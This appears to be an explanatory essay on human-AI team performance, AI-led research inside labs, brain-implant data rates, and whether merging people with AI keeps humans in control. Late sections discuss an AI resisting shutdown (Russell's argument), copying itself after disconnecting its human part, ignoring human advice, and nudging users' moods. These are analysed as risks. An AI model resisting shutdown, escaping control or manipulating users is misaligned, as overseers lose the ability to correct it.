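Those studies used old systems, and most of the AI in the 2024 analysis could not generate text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, drawing on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Teams again beat humans alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better partner alone, this time by 0.35. The confidence interval for that shortfall (0.18 to 0.52) overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so the larger figure isn't good evidence that teams are getting worse.

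In the newer analysis, teams came closer to synergy when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. In 2024 only three experiments had tried a fixed division like this, too few to show an effect. Dividing the work avoids the problem in the hotel-review task, where a weaker judge makes every final decision. But the experiments that divided the work also differed in other ways, which may explain the link.

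The 2026 numbers have some limitations. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Just 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes include the AI working alone, and only those can be used to measure synergy. Peer review also takes time, so many of the systems tested were well behind the best available in October 2026. Still, two largely separate bodies of research have found that when a machine is better than a human, giving the human the final say usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

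### Human involvement in AI research

Machines have an advantage in short experiments with an answer key. Research is harder to automate because somebody has to choose the question and notice when an approach is failing. But AI companies have a strong reason to remove people from the work if they can, because the work would go faster.

So far, AI agents have replaced people in only part of the research process. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully in the previous six months. An intervention might have rescued the task, or the researcher might have changed her mind, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without one. It also doesn't measure how long she spent. By mid-August, the company's research staff were getting 3.1 working days of agent effort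 for each day of their own, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that rates research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. One level lower, it "collaborates", doing large pieces under close direction. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured.

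The index depends heavily on Claude's own judgment. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, one Claude model studied how staff did them, and another assigned the ratings. Access to the company's records doesn't settle everything either, because much of the confidential evidence METR's investigators saw had several plausible interpretations, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even an accurate index wouldn't show how much supervision adds, because a supervisor may be catching serious mistakes or just approving good work.

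Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* bears more directly on the question of overruling. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step, and a separate Claude that knew how the session ended compared their answers with the human's choice. Opus 4.5 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, a few months later, did so 64% of the time. These figures overstate how well the models would do on ordinary decisions, because the human had gone wrong in every case. Even so, Mythos Preview failed to improve on the human's choice about a third of the time.

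Whether a human adds anything depends largely on whether somebody has already defined success. Anthropic gave its agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

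In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks without scoring rules. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

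The agents asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and finished with more than half the budget unspent. They already had plenty of criticism, so a useful human partner would have told them on the second day to start again.

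Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred approach to the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, but stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents only on their own, so they showed where the agents lacked help but didn't measure how much a human would have improved the result.

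### From today's machines to a superintelligence

None of this evidence concerns a superintelligence. Chess engines are superhuman at one game, GPT-4 is an old model, and the research agents still lack judgment that good scientists have. The sizes of the gains and losses apply to those systems and the people who worked with them.

The condition for synergy does carry over, because it is only arithmetic. The pattern in the table does too. As the machine makes fewer mistakes, the human has fewer to fix and must judge more accurately when to step in.

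The losses in the experiments apply less well to a superintelligence, because the human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. A superintelligence that was free to choose would presumably make the final decision itself and treat the human as an adviser. It could learn which kinds of advice were reliable and ignore the rest, so bad advice would do little harm. It would then only have to decide whether good advice was worth the effort of getting it.

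Suppose a person's advice improves one decision in 10,000, and each improvement is worth $1,000. A consultation is then worth 10 cents on average. If it takes a minute of someone's time at $30 an hour, it costs 50 cents, so the AI does better not to ask. But if the AI can identify the 1% of its decisions that contains all the improvements, a consultation on one of those is worth $10 on average, which is more than it costs. A superintelligence might therefore ignore people nearly all the time and still consult them occasionally, as long as they knew something it could not learn more cheaply another way.

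A human seems most likely to add something by catching the machine's blind spots. But in the Go example, Pelrine did not discover KataGo's weakness himself. Researchers had trained another program to search for one, and he copied its method. This makes the example less encouraging for humans, because other AIs can evidently supply a different point of view, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggested.

People know some things firsthand, above all what they want. An AI that aimed to please them would have to keep asking them, or at least keep watching them, while an AI indifferent to their welfare would need that knowledge only to bargain with them or manipulate them. A faster link between brain and machine could cut the cost of consulting a person to well below 50 cents, but it would not make the person right more often.

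## How much can pass between a brain and a machine?

An implant would make people quicker to consult only if it carried information faster than speech and fingers do. Engineers measure information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of the 64 squares on a chessboard takes six. A brain-computer interface has one data rate for reading signals out of the brain and another for writing them in. Most of the recent progress has been in reading.

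### From spikes to sentences

Neurons signal each other with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode close to a neuron picks up each spike as a small dip in voltage. When a paralysed person tries to speak or move, neurons in the motor cortex, which controls the muscles, still fire in patterns that depend on the intended movement. An implant records those patterns, and a program called a decoder translates them into words or cursor movements.

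Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one such system in detail. Its user has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and only practised listeners can follow his speech. In 2023, surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. The system turns his attempts to speak into text in five steps:

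1. Each of the 256 electrodes measures voltage 30,000 times a second, and software filters out most of the noise.
2. A computer counts a spike whenever the voltage dips to 4.5 times its typical fluctuation. It also measures the strength of the signal, which gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the latest numbers into a probability for each of 39 English speech sounds and for silence.
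4. Language models combine these probabilities with information about which words tend to follow which, and select the likeliest sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice that resembles the man's own can read them aloud.

The network learns the third step from examples. The man tries to say a sentence shown on a screen, so the researchers know which sounds the decoder should find in the recording. Because the signals drift from day to day, the software keeps retraining itself as he uses it. A cursor decoder learns in a similar way, but he imagines moving his hand towards a target instead of trying to speak. The electrodes take a total of 7.7 million measurements a second, from which the system produces about one word a second.

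### What implants have achieved

The man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, compared with 6.3 a minute with his old head-controlled mouse. He rated 53% of the sentences exactly right and another 26% mostly right, and he corrected 13%.

When the study's only participant tried to voice prompted sentences, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right, but at only 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, he reached 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. Wires run through his skin to a rack of computers, and carers need about 20 minutes to set up the system each day.

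Some earlier systems were faster. A review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, lists one that reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and another that reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000. It gives the rate of natural conversation as 160 words a minute.

All these systems decode attempts to speak, which is very different from reading thoughts. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports experiments from 2025 in which three people said sentences only in their heads. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 14% to 33% of words wrong. For the two participants who tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got 26% to 54% wrong. The participants were deliberately saying sentences the researchers had given them, so the decoder wasn't picking up passing thoughts.

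Cursor control is slower than speech. The man in the study by Card and colleagues reached 2.9 bits per second with his implant on a grid of 196 squares, or about one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. On a grid of 36 larger squares, he reached 1.7 bits per second with the implant and 2.6 with an eye tracker. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports roughly 5 to 6 bits per second for able-bodied people using an ordinary mouse, although pointing tests differ in how they count bits.

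Neuralink claims higher cursor speeds for its wireless implant, which sits in the skull and records through flexible threads that a robot inserts into the brain. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French summary of the company's announcements, reports 21 participants by late January 2026. Several had reached 8 to 10 bits per second with a cursor, which Neuralink says is the average for a mouse, and some had typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. The hospital that operated on the British patients confirms in UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* that it treated seven in late 2025.

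By November 2026, Neuralink reported more than 30 participants. Silverman writes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company also announced US Food and Drug Administration approval for a pivotal trial, the kind whose results can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental.

In the best-known complication, some of the threads pulled out of the brain of the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh. *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them* (Blackwell, 2026) says that 85% of his 1,024 electrodes failed, but the article appeared on a minor website and needs better support. According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink claims that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after the company made changes, and that the device has caused no serious adverse events. A trial report listing every complication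 would be much stronger evidence. Card and colleagues found that over 90% of the electrodes on each of their grids still detected spikes after 19 months, but their paper does not report the trial's safety results.

### Why writing is harder than reading

A decoder that reads brain activity can tolerate mistakes. If one electrode misses a spike, others may pick up the same intention, and a language model can correct a wrong sound. Writing to the brain leaves less room for error, yet current from an electrode excites many cells around its tip, along with passing nerve fibres, so it can't easily reproduce a pattern in which some neurons fire and their neighbours stay quiet. Engineers also lack good examples to learn from. They can record a woman's brain while she tries to say "water", but the recording doesn't show which part of the activity they would have to recreate to make her think of water.

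Sending signals into the brain works best along pathways that normally carry signals from a sense organ. A cochlear implant has at most about two dozen electrodes, yet by stimulating the auditory nerve it lets many deaf people follow speech after some practice. Sight has been harder to restore. In a trial published in 2025, an implant with 378 light-sensitive pixels allowed most of the participants with macular degeneration who completed a year of follow-up to read letters and words again. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) had called retinal implants "altogether unsuccessful" because every recipient was still legally blind, a judgement that now looks too harsh. The restored sight is still very coarse, though, since a healthy optic nerve has about a million fibres.

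There is no sense organ for facts and ideas that a device could use to deliver them. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that brains, unlike computers, have no standard format for storing information, and that each develops its own way of representing concepts. Some evidence suggests that the concepts themselves differ too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. An engineer who learned to write "penguin" into one brain would probably have to work out how to do it again for each new person.

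Physical skills are even harder to transfer. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, considers copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting errors, and people develop that fit by practising with their own bodies. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice, and leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge into a brain.

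### Plans for a wider connection

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to avoid placing implants in brain tissue. In its launch statement, quoted in NR Times' *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman's brain-computer interface startup*, the company proposes connecting with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and sending information in and out by ultrasound. It aims to raise bandwidth and coverage of the brain by "several orders of magnitude".

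The project grew out of Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that built an ultrasound brain imager called Forest-1 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Ultrasound reaches deeper than electrodes and can cover more of the brain. But it usually detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind neurons' firing by a second or more, so it is a slow way to follow speech. Molecules that made neurons' activity directly visible to ultrasound might remove the delay. In its launch statement, the company says recent breakthroughs have convinced it that its approach is possible, but this is much weaker evidence than a demonstration in people.

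The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first funding round. *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (Bowden, 2026) gives $250 million, which may be rounded. OpenAI confirms in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was "participating" in the round, but The Decoder could not establish how much OpenAI invested.

Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) reports that Neuralink received a US patent in November 2026 on an interface made of living neurons. Technicians would grow the neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into the tissue. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity, and light would send signals to them. This might avoid the damage done by threads, which displace tissue, but the patent doesn't show that the device works.

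Subsense, a start-up that Kurzweil joined in September 2026, hopes to replace surgery with nanoparticles, which are far smaller than a cell. It too has not yet shown that it can connect a person to a computer this way.

### Ten bits per second

Better hardware will help only as far as the brain can keep up with it. Zheng and Meister surveyed decades of measurements and estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. They count the different results a person could have produced in a given time and ignore variations that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. For a fast typist copying text at 120 words a minute, the sum is:

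2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

The estimate of one bit per letter is lower than the 4.7 bits needed to choose among 26 equally likely letters because English is predictable. Readers can often guess the next letter, and a letter they could have guessed adds little information. Typists rely on this predictability, and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. The researchers told The Transmitter that the typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings in the next second, which matches 10 bits per second because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

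Finger speed doesn't seem to be what limits how fast people handle information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements. One record holder memorised his in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, before making any moves. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

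The calculation used for the typist also puts implants on the same scale as ordinary ways of communicating. The table applies it to each speed in words per minute, without deducting for errors.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Head-controlled mouse, used by the man with ALS | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3.0 |
| His speech implant at home | 56 | 4.7 |
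| Fastest speech implant in the review, with a small vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Natural conversation | 160 | 13.3 |

Going from 0.5 to 4.7 bits per second is an enormous gain for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person would communicate more slowly with the same implant than they do now.

The figure of 10 is only a rough average. The survey's own table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and object recognition at 30 to 50. The survey also cites a study of 17 languages that puts speech at 39, about three times the figure calculated for the typist, partly because the two methods allow for different amounts of predictability. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle's reply on the website of the implant maker Paradromics, describes the limit as less than 50 bits per second. That description is probably safer,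 and even 50 bits per second is extremely slow by a computer's standards.

A more fundamental objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He is surely right about movement, and an implant that controlled a whole robotic body might need that rate. But he also called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are what matter for exchanging ideas with an AI.

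People might also learn far more unconsciously than they can report. In response, Zheng and Meister point to an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to seeing edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, but learning that range takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This shows that a visible change in the brain can contain very little information, though one example doesn't rule out unconscious learning that takes in much more.

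The objection most relevant to merging is Jiang's point that all the measurements end in something a person does with an ordinary body. They therefore can't exclude a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain that never reaches the mouth or hands. The speedcubing result counts against a large hidden stream, since people took in the cube no faster than they performed other tasks. Jiang regards the size of any such stream as an open question for experiments to settle. The inner-speech results can't settle it, because a decoder that gets a quarter or more of the words wrong gives little evidence of how fast the thoughts were.

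### Is bandwidth the obstacle?

Musk has said that "you just can't communicate through your fingers" because they are too slow. Zheng and Meister call the belief behind this remark "the Musk illusion". People feel as if they were having a thousand thoughts at once because they could have any one of them in the next second, but the thoughts come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would exchange about 10 bits per second with a computer through any implant, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

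Bostrom had made a similar argument about input in 2014. The retina already sends the brain almost 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the cortex specialises in making sense of them. Extracting their meaning is the slow part, so a second cable into the brain would mostly deliver data that it couldn't use. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* explains that the retinal figure is extrapolated from recordings in guinea pigs. Even if the figure were ten times too high, the eye would still deliver 100,000 times the 10 bits per second that people act on.

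Bostrom's reply does not fully answer Musk, whose main complaint is about output. Taking in information quickly through the eyes would not help someone who thinks faster than they can type. The speedcubing and memory results are good, though not conclusive, evidence that people think and express themselves at similar speeds, as is the finding that people who switch from typing to speaking are only about a third faster. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, but admitted that nobody knows why it exists.

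Suppose Musk is partly right and an implant raises a person's output from 10 bits per second to 50. In his comparison, the AI communicates at a terabit (a trillion bits) per second. It would then be 20 billion times faster than the person, down from 100 billion times. People would notice the improvement, but an AI that found them too slow before would still find them too slow.

More electrodes could still be useful because they make decoding more accurate and might pick up information that people don't choose to express. Jiang expects a high-bandwidth implant to detect attention, fatigue, emotion and movements that a person prepares and then cancels. None of this counts as communication until the person confirms it, because people don't necessarily mean to say every word that comes to mind. But an AI could learn a lot about people's preferences from such signals, even if people expressed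 themselves no faster.

### Which kinds of merging does this evidence concern?

The evidence mostly concerns the weaker kinds of merging. Implants can already replace a keyboard, a mouse or a lost voice, and they will probably get better at it. They would give a healthy person another way to use an AI as a tool, at a speed that depends largely on how fast the person thinks. They don't make the person and the machine think as one system.

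Even a perfect speech implant would not show that artificial parts can gradually replace living brain tissue, because it reads the output of the motor cortex but does none of its work. To test replacement, engineers would have to remove or silence some tissue involved in thinking and see whether a device could do the same job while the person carried on as before.

Uploading depends even less on these data rates, because the brain's contents don't have to pass through a person's speech or senses. If the limit of 10 bits per second comes from how biological brains work, it might not apply to a mind that had replaced enough of its biology, but that mind would have given up the part that made it human.

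## Would the human part of a merged mind keep a role?

Yampolskiy argues that even if engineers overcame the limits of today's implants and fully merged a person with an AI, the person wouldn't keep control for long. He accepts that cyborgs would benefit at first, while their AI was narrow. But the AI would keep improving while the brain did not, until the brain only slowed the system down and had nothing of value to offer. The person would then lose control, "either explicitly or at least implicitly".

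The human part could lose its role explicitly, if the system cut the connection, or implicitly, if the system acted too fast for the brain to contribute. Trading firms already use programs that place orders in millionths of a second, within limits that people have set. A trader watching the screen can stop the program but can't take part in any single trade. The brain in a hybrid could end up in the same position, still connected but informed only after the event.

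The argument makes claims about both speed and value, but a slow partner can be worth waiting for if it knows something the AI doesn't. Yampolskiy says that adding a human-level mind to a general AI "adds nothing", but this follows from his definition of a general AI as one that can learn anything another agent can. An AI that can learn what a person wants may not know it yet. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who fail to notice how much of their information the AI already has. Past some level of ability, the AI in the model does better alone. A person who combined their own information with the AI's perfectly would always add something. Whether a hybrid should wait for that contribution depends on how much it loses by waiting.

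### The cost of a slow part

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out the cost in 1967 for computers with many processors. Take a job made up of equal steps, and let *h* be the share of steps that must pass through the brain. The machine does the rest *s* times faster than the brain would. By Amdahl's law, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose the job would take a person 10,000 hours, *h* is 1% and *s* is 10,000. The brain's share takes 100 hours, and the machine does the other 9,900 hours of work in 59 minutes. The hybrid needs about 101 hours in total, so it is about 99 times as fast as the person alone, and its machine part is idle for 99% of that time. If *h* is 0.01% instead, the brain and the machine need about an hour each, and the hybrid is about 5,000 times as fast as the person.

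| Share of steps through the brain | Gain if the machine is 10,000 times faster | Gain if it is 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| 0.0001% | 9,900 | 500,000 |
| None | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The gain cannot exceed 1/*h*, however fast the machine is. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same formula to AI-assisted chip design. If generating a design takes a fifth of the project's time and AI makes that stage 20 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.235 times faster.

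According to the paper, real work also isn't a single queue of steps, so a hybrid could start other jobs while its brain was thinking about the first. But if every job needs an hour of the same brain's time, the hybrid can't finish more than one job an hour, however many it runs at once.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a more flexible limit for research. Let L be the output of human researchers working alone, α the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ a measure of how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. For σ below 1, research output can't exceed

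L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

even with unlimited computing power. Suppose AI can do 99% of the tasks. If no task can stand in for another (σ close to 0), the ceiling is 100 times the human output, the same as Amdahl's. If σ is ½, it rises to 10,000 times. A hybrid might, for example, run thousands of extra experiments instead of waiting for its human half to pick the most promising one. That would get round the bottleneck, but only by relying less on the person.

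### Competition between hybrids

Suppose two hybrids compete for the same contracts. One puts 1% of the steps through its brain and takes 101 hours to do the job. The other puts 0.01% through its brain and takes two hours. If customers choose the faster supplier, the slower hybrid must reduce its brain's share of the steps or lose the work. It can do this without surgery. The person first approves decisions in batches, then looks only at unusual ones, and finally lets the machine decide which ones are unusual.

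The pressure to cut the brain's share of the steps, *h*, weakens as *h* approaches 1/*s*, where *s* is the machine's speed relative to a human's. At 10,000 times human speed, cutting the share from 1% to 0.01% makes the hybrid 50 times faster, but then removing the brain altogether only doubles its speed. Many owners might accept that loss to stay involved. But as machines get faster, the brain's share must shrink to keep the loss that small. At a million times human speed, a hybrid that ran 0.01% of its steps in a brain would be about 100 times slower than a machine without one.

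Physical work makes much more difference. If the same job also needs 2,000 hours (about twelve weeks) in a chip plant, the two hybrids finish in 2,101 and 2,002 hours, less than 5% apart. A person could spend several days thinking about such a project without delaying it much. So competition would push people out of software and finance long before it pushed them out of building power stations.

The pressure to bypass the slower human part also requires competitors. The person in the world's only hybrid could think as slowly as they liked, as long as the machine part allowed it. Governments could require human approval for important decisions, but the rule would have to cover every hybrid and every AI with no human part. Otherwise, those exempt from it would take the work.

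### Could the brain supply the goals?

Musk would give the brain a job that takes hardly any time. In 2018 remarks collected by the quotation archive organism.earth, he describes the best case as AI serving as a "tertiary cognition layer" on top of the limbic system and the cortex. If billions of people joined in, he says, the outcome for humanity would be "the sum of human will". The new layer would be "vastly more intelligent than the cortex" but coexist peacefully with it, according to Inverse's *Elon Musk Says Neuralink Could Bring A.I. Superintelligence to the Brain*. He says the machine would serve the whole brain as the cortex serves the limbic system.

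Suppose a person spends an hour a day telling the machine what they want, and the machine stands idle for that hour and works for the other 23. It loses about 4% of its time, whatever its speed, so Amdahl's law is not an objection to this arrangement. Even at ten bits per second, the person can give about 7,000 words of instructions in an hour.

Having to check the AI's work could limit how fast a merged mind operates. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides the human effort in AI-assisted work into specifying the goal, checking the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces. In one of its simulations, specifying a decision from scratch takes one unit of effort, and checking any decision takes 0.05. When the AI can infer nothing about what the person wants, total effort is 1.05 units per decision. When it can infer 99%, effort falls to 0.06, of which 0.05 is checking.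 Liang assumed the 0.05 rather than measuring it, so the result is only an illustration. But if the brain still had to do 0.06 of the work a person would do alone, a hybrid could be at most about 17 times faster than that person.

Under Liang's assumptions, human effort either grows in proportion to the task or, once the AI can handle everything including the checking, falls to a fixed amount, with no stage in between. He thinks the model is most likely to fail if AIs learn during a task, since the person might then have to specify less and less. He also leaves out AIs that develop goals of their own.

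Someone who supplied only the goals would have to trust the machine to carry them out mostly unchecked. Musk's comparison to the cortex and the limbic system gives little reason for that trust. Those two parts of the brain grow from the same genes, share a blood supply and die together. The machine part of a hybrid might be able to copy itself elsewhere and keep running after disconnecting the human part, whereas the cortex cannot do either. Even with its close ties to the limbic system, the cortex can satisfy an older drive while preventing what that drive evolved to achieve, as when people use contraception to have sex without reproducing.

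A machine with access to the brain might also change the wants it was supposed to serve. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) warns that an AI trained to maximise speed or engagement could learn to nudge its user's moods and choices. The user might not notice, because much of what an implant records lies below awareness. This is a prediction based on how AI systems behave elsewhere, but it concerns the one job that Musk leaves to the human, being the source of will. A person whose wants the machine had shaped would still feel that those wants were their own.

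Whether that person would be in control depends partly on what control means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) asks whether it means dictating what other things do or achieving what we want. Yampolskiy gives the example of a car whose passenger tells it to stop. A car under explicit control stops at once, in the middle of the highway. An aligned car works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. A car with delegated control doesn't wait for a command and drives to the gym, because it believes the passenger needs the exercise. Musk's benign AI, which tries to make the limbic system happy, is most like the car that drives to the gym. That car's passenger may get what they want, but only as long as the car is right about what that is.

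### Does merging make an AI safe?

Musk regards brain interfaces as the best defence against an alarming AI future, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). Merging might protect people by letting them keep up with hostile AIs, or by giving the AI they merge with human aims.

In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2019) describes, and questions, the idea that people must enhance their brains so as not to "succumb to hostile superintelligent AIs". Amdahl's law is a serious problem for the hope that enhancement would let people keep up. On equal hardware, a hostile AI without a human brain would be faster than any hybrid that still consulted one. Enhanced people might hold their own against weaker AIs, or against a superintelligence if they had far more computing power, but the brain itself would still slow them down.

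Strad, a self-described newcomer writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that making AI a part of us would tie its motives to ours more strongly than programming could, but doubts that the connection would give people full control. Bostrom had considered a more careful version, which *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) lists among his control methods as augmentation, or adding AI to a "benign" system such as the human brain. Engineers would start with a mind whose motives were already acceptable and make it more intelligent. If they added only memory and calculation, the person's aims would be the only ones in the system, so the AI would have no aims of its own to align.

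This is the best case for merging as a safety measure, and it may hold for modest improvements, but it weakens as the machine takes over the planning. To make plans, the machine needs a goal, and if the brain is too slow to supervise it, the outcome depends on whether that goal matches what the person wants. Building a machine with the right goal is the alignment problem. Engineers who had solved it could presumably build a separate AI with the same goal, so nobody would need to merge for safety. If they hadn't solved it, merging would connect a misaligned AI to a person's brain.

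The person could try to disconnect the machine, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* argues that a superintelligent machine with a fixed objective would already have taken steps to prevent that. It would do so even without a wish to stay alive, because it would fail at its objective once somebody switched it off. In a hybrid, the machine may also be able to influence the moods of the person who would switch it off.

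In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell also objects that if people need brain surgery to survive the threat from their own technology, they probably made a mistake earlier. The objection doesn't show that the surgery would fail, and somebody already facing a dangerous AI might reasonably accept it. But while developers can still choose what to build, the objection is a good reason to change the AI rather than the people. Russell wants developers to stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective.

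A link to the brain could still help with alignment. It might detect that a woman was uneasy about a plan before she could say why, and an AI designed to care about her wishes could then stop and ask. An AI without that concern could use the same signal to learn how to calm her down.

Augmentation is also safe only if the human is benign. Yampolskiy points out that people are not safe to themselves or to others, so leaving a human in control doesn't guarantee safe actions. Musk would offer the technology to everybody so that no one person decides the outcome. But many of those billions of enhanced people would have conflicting aims, and they would be under the competitive pressure that shrinks the brain's role.

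### Which would come first?

Merging can defend against superintelligence only if it arrives first, and Scott Alexander expects it to arrive later. On Astral Codex Ten, he suggests that for perhaps ten years AIs may outperform humans while hybrids of the two outperform either alone, as in chess after Deep Blue. He thinks this period will be over by the time anyone can merge, because AIs will have to solve the technical problems first.

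If he is right, the strategy fails, because people would be relying on a superintelligence to design the operation meant to protect them from it. If that AI cared about them, they wouldn't need the protection, though they might want the enhancement for other reasons. If it didn't, they would be foolish to let it alter their brains, and it would have little reason to offer.

Forecasts by people who favour merging also suggest that superintelligence will come before merging. The Nation (2026) reports that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all expect superintelligence within five years. It also quotes Altman's 2025 remark that "the merge happens slowly". Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years, and that he wanted to give disabled patients faster communication than healthy people have. He said healthy people might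 consider enhancement once thousands of users had had implants for years with minimal risk. Neuralink had just over 30 participants in November 2026, so even on Musk's plan healthy people would probably have to wait until the 2030s.

AI might speed up implant research, but it would speed up the trials less, because researchers have to follow patients for years to learn whether an implant stays safe that long. Liang argues similarly that an AI that designed the perfect drug in seconds would still have to wait for clinical trials. A new AI model, by contrast, can reach millions of users without surgery.

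Superintelligence may not arrive before implants that could merge a person with an AI. The heads of AI companies have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, and if superintelligence takes several decades, implants will have time to improve. For merging to come first, though, implants would have to do much more than help people type faster, and no current trial shows how to achieve that.

### Would the person survive?

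A more drastic way to escape the bottleneck is to replace the brain. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks that humans who want to match the speed and capacity of machines "will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". That would mean either replacing the brain gradually or uploading. Yampolskiy concedes in a footnote that uploading may solve the problem of the slow brain, but says it would replace humanity with essentially a different species.

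Schneider worries about the individual. In a Nautilus extract from her book *Artificial You*, she argues that people who enhance themselves radically may be ending their lives without knowing it. Whether they are depends on what a person is. If a person is essentially a brain, nobody survives without one. Kurzweil and many others who favour merging think a person is the particular pattern in which a brain processes information, and that pattern could move to a computer. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream, which lasts for hours although the molecules change all the time.

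Schneider tests this view on Jake Sullivan, the hero of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android, expecting to wake up in the new body. The scan works, but he gets up from the scanner in his old body, still dying, while the android wakes up believing it is Jake. Both have Jake's pattern, but they can't both be the same person, so the pattern alone doesn't make someone Jake. The pattern and a continuous path through space and time might together be enough, but then the man who got up from the scanner is Jake and the android is somebody new.

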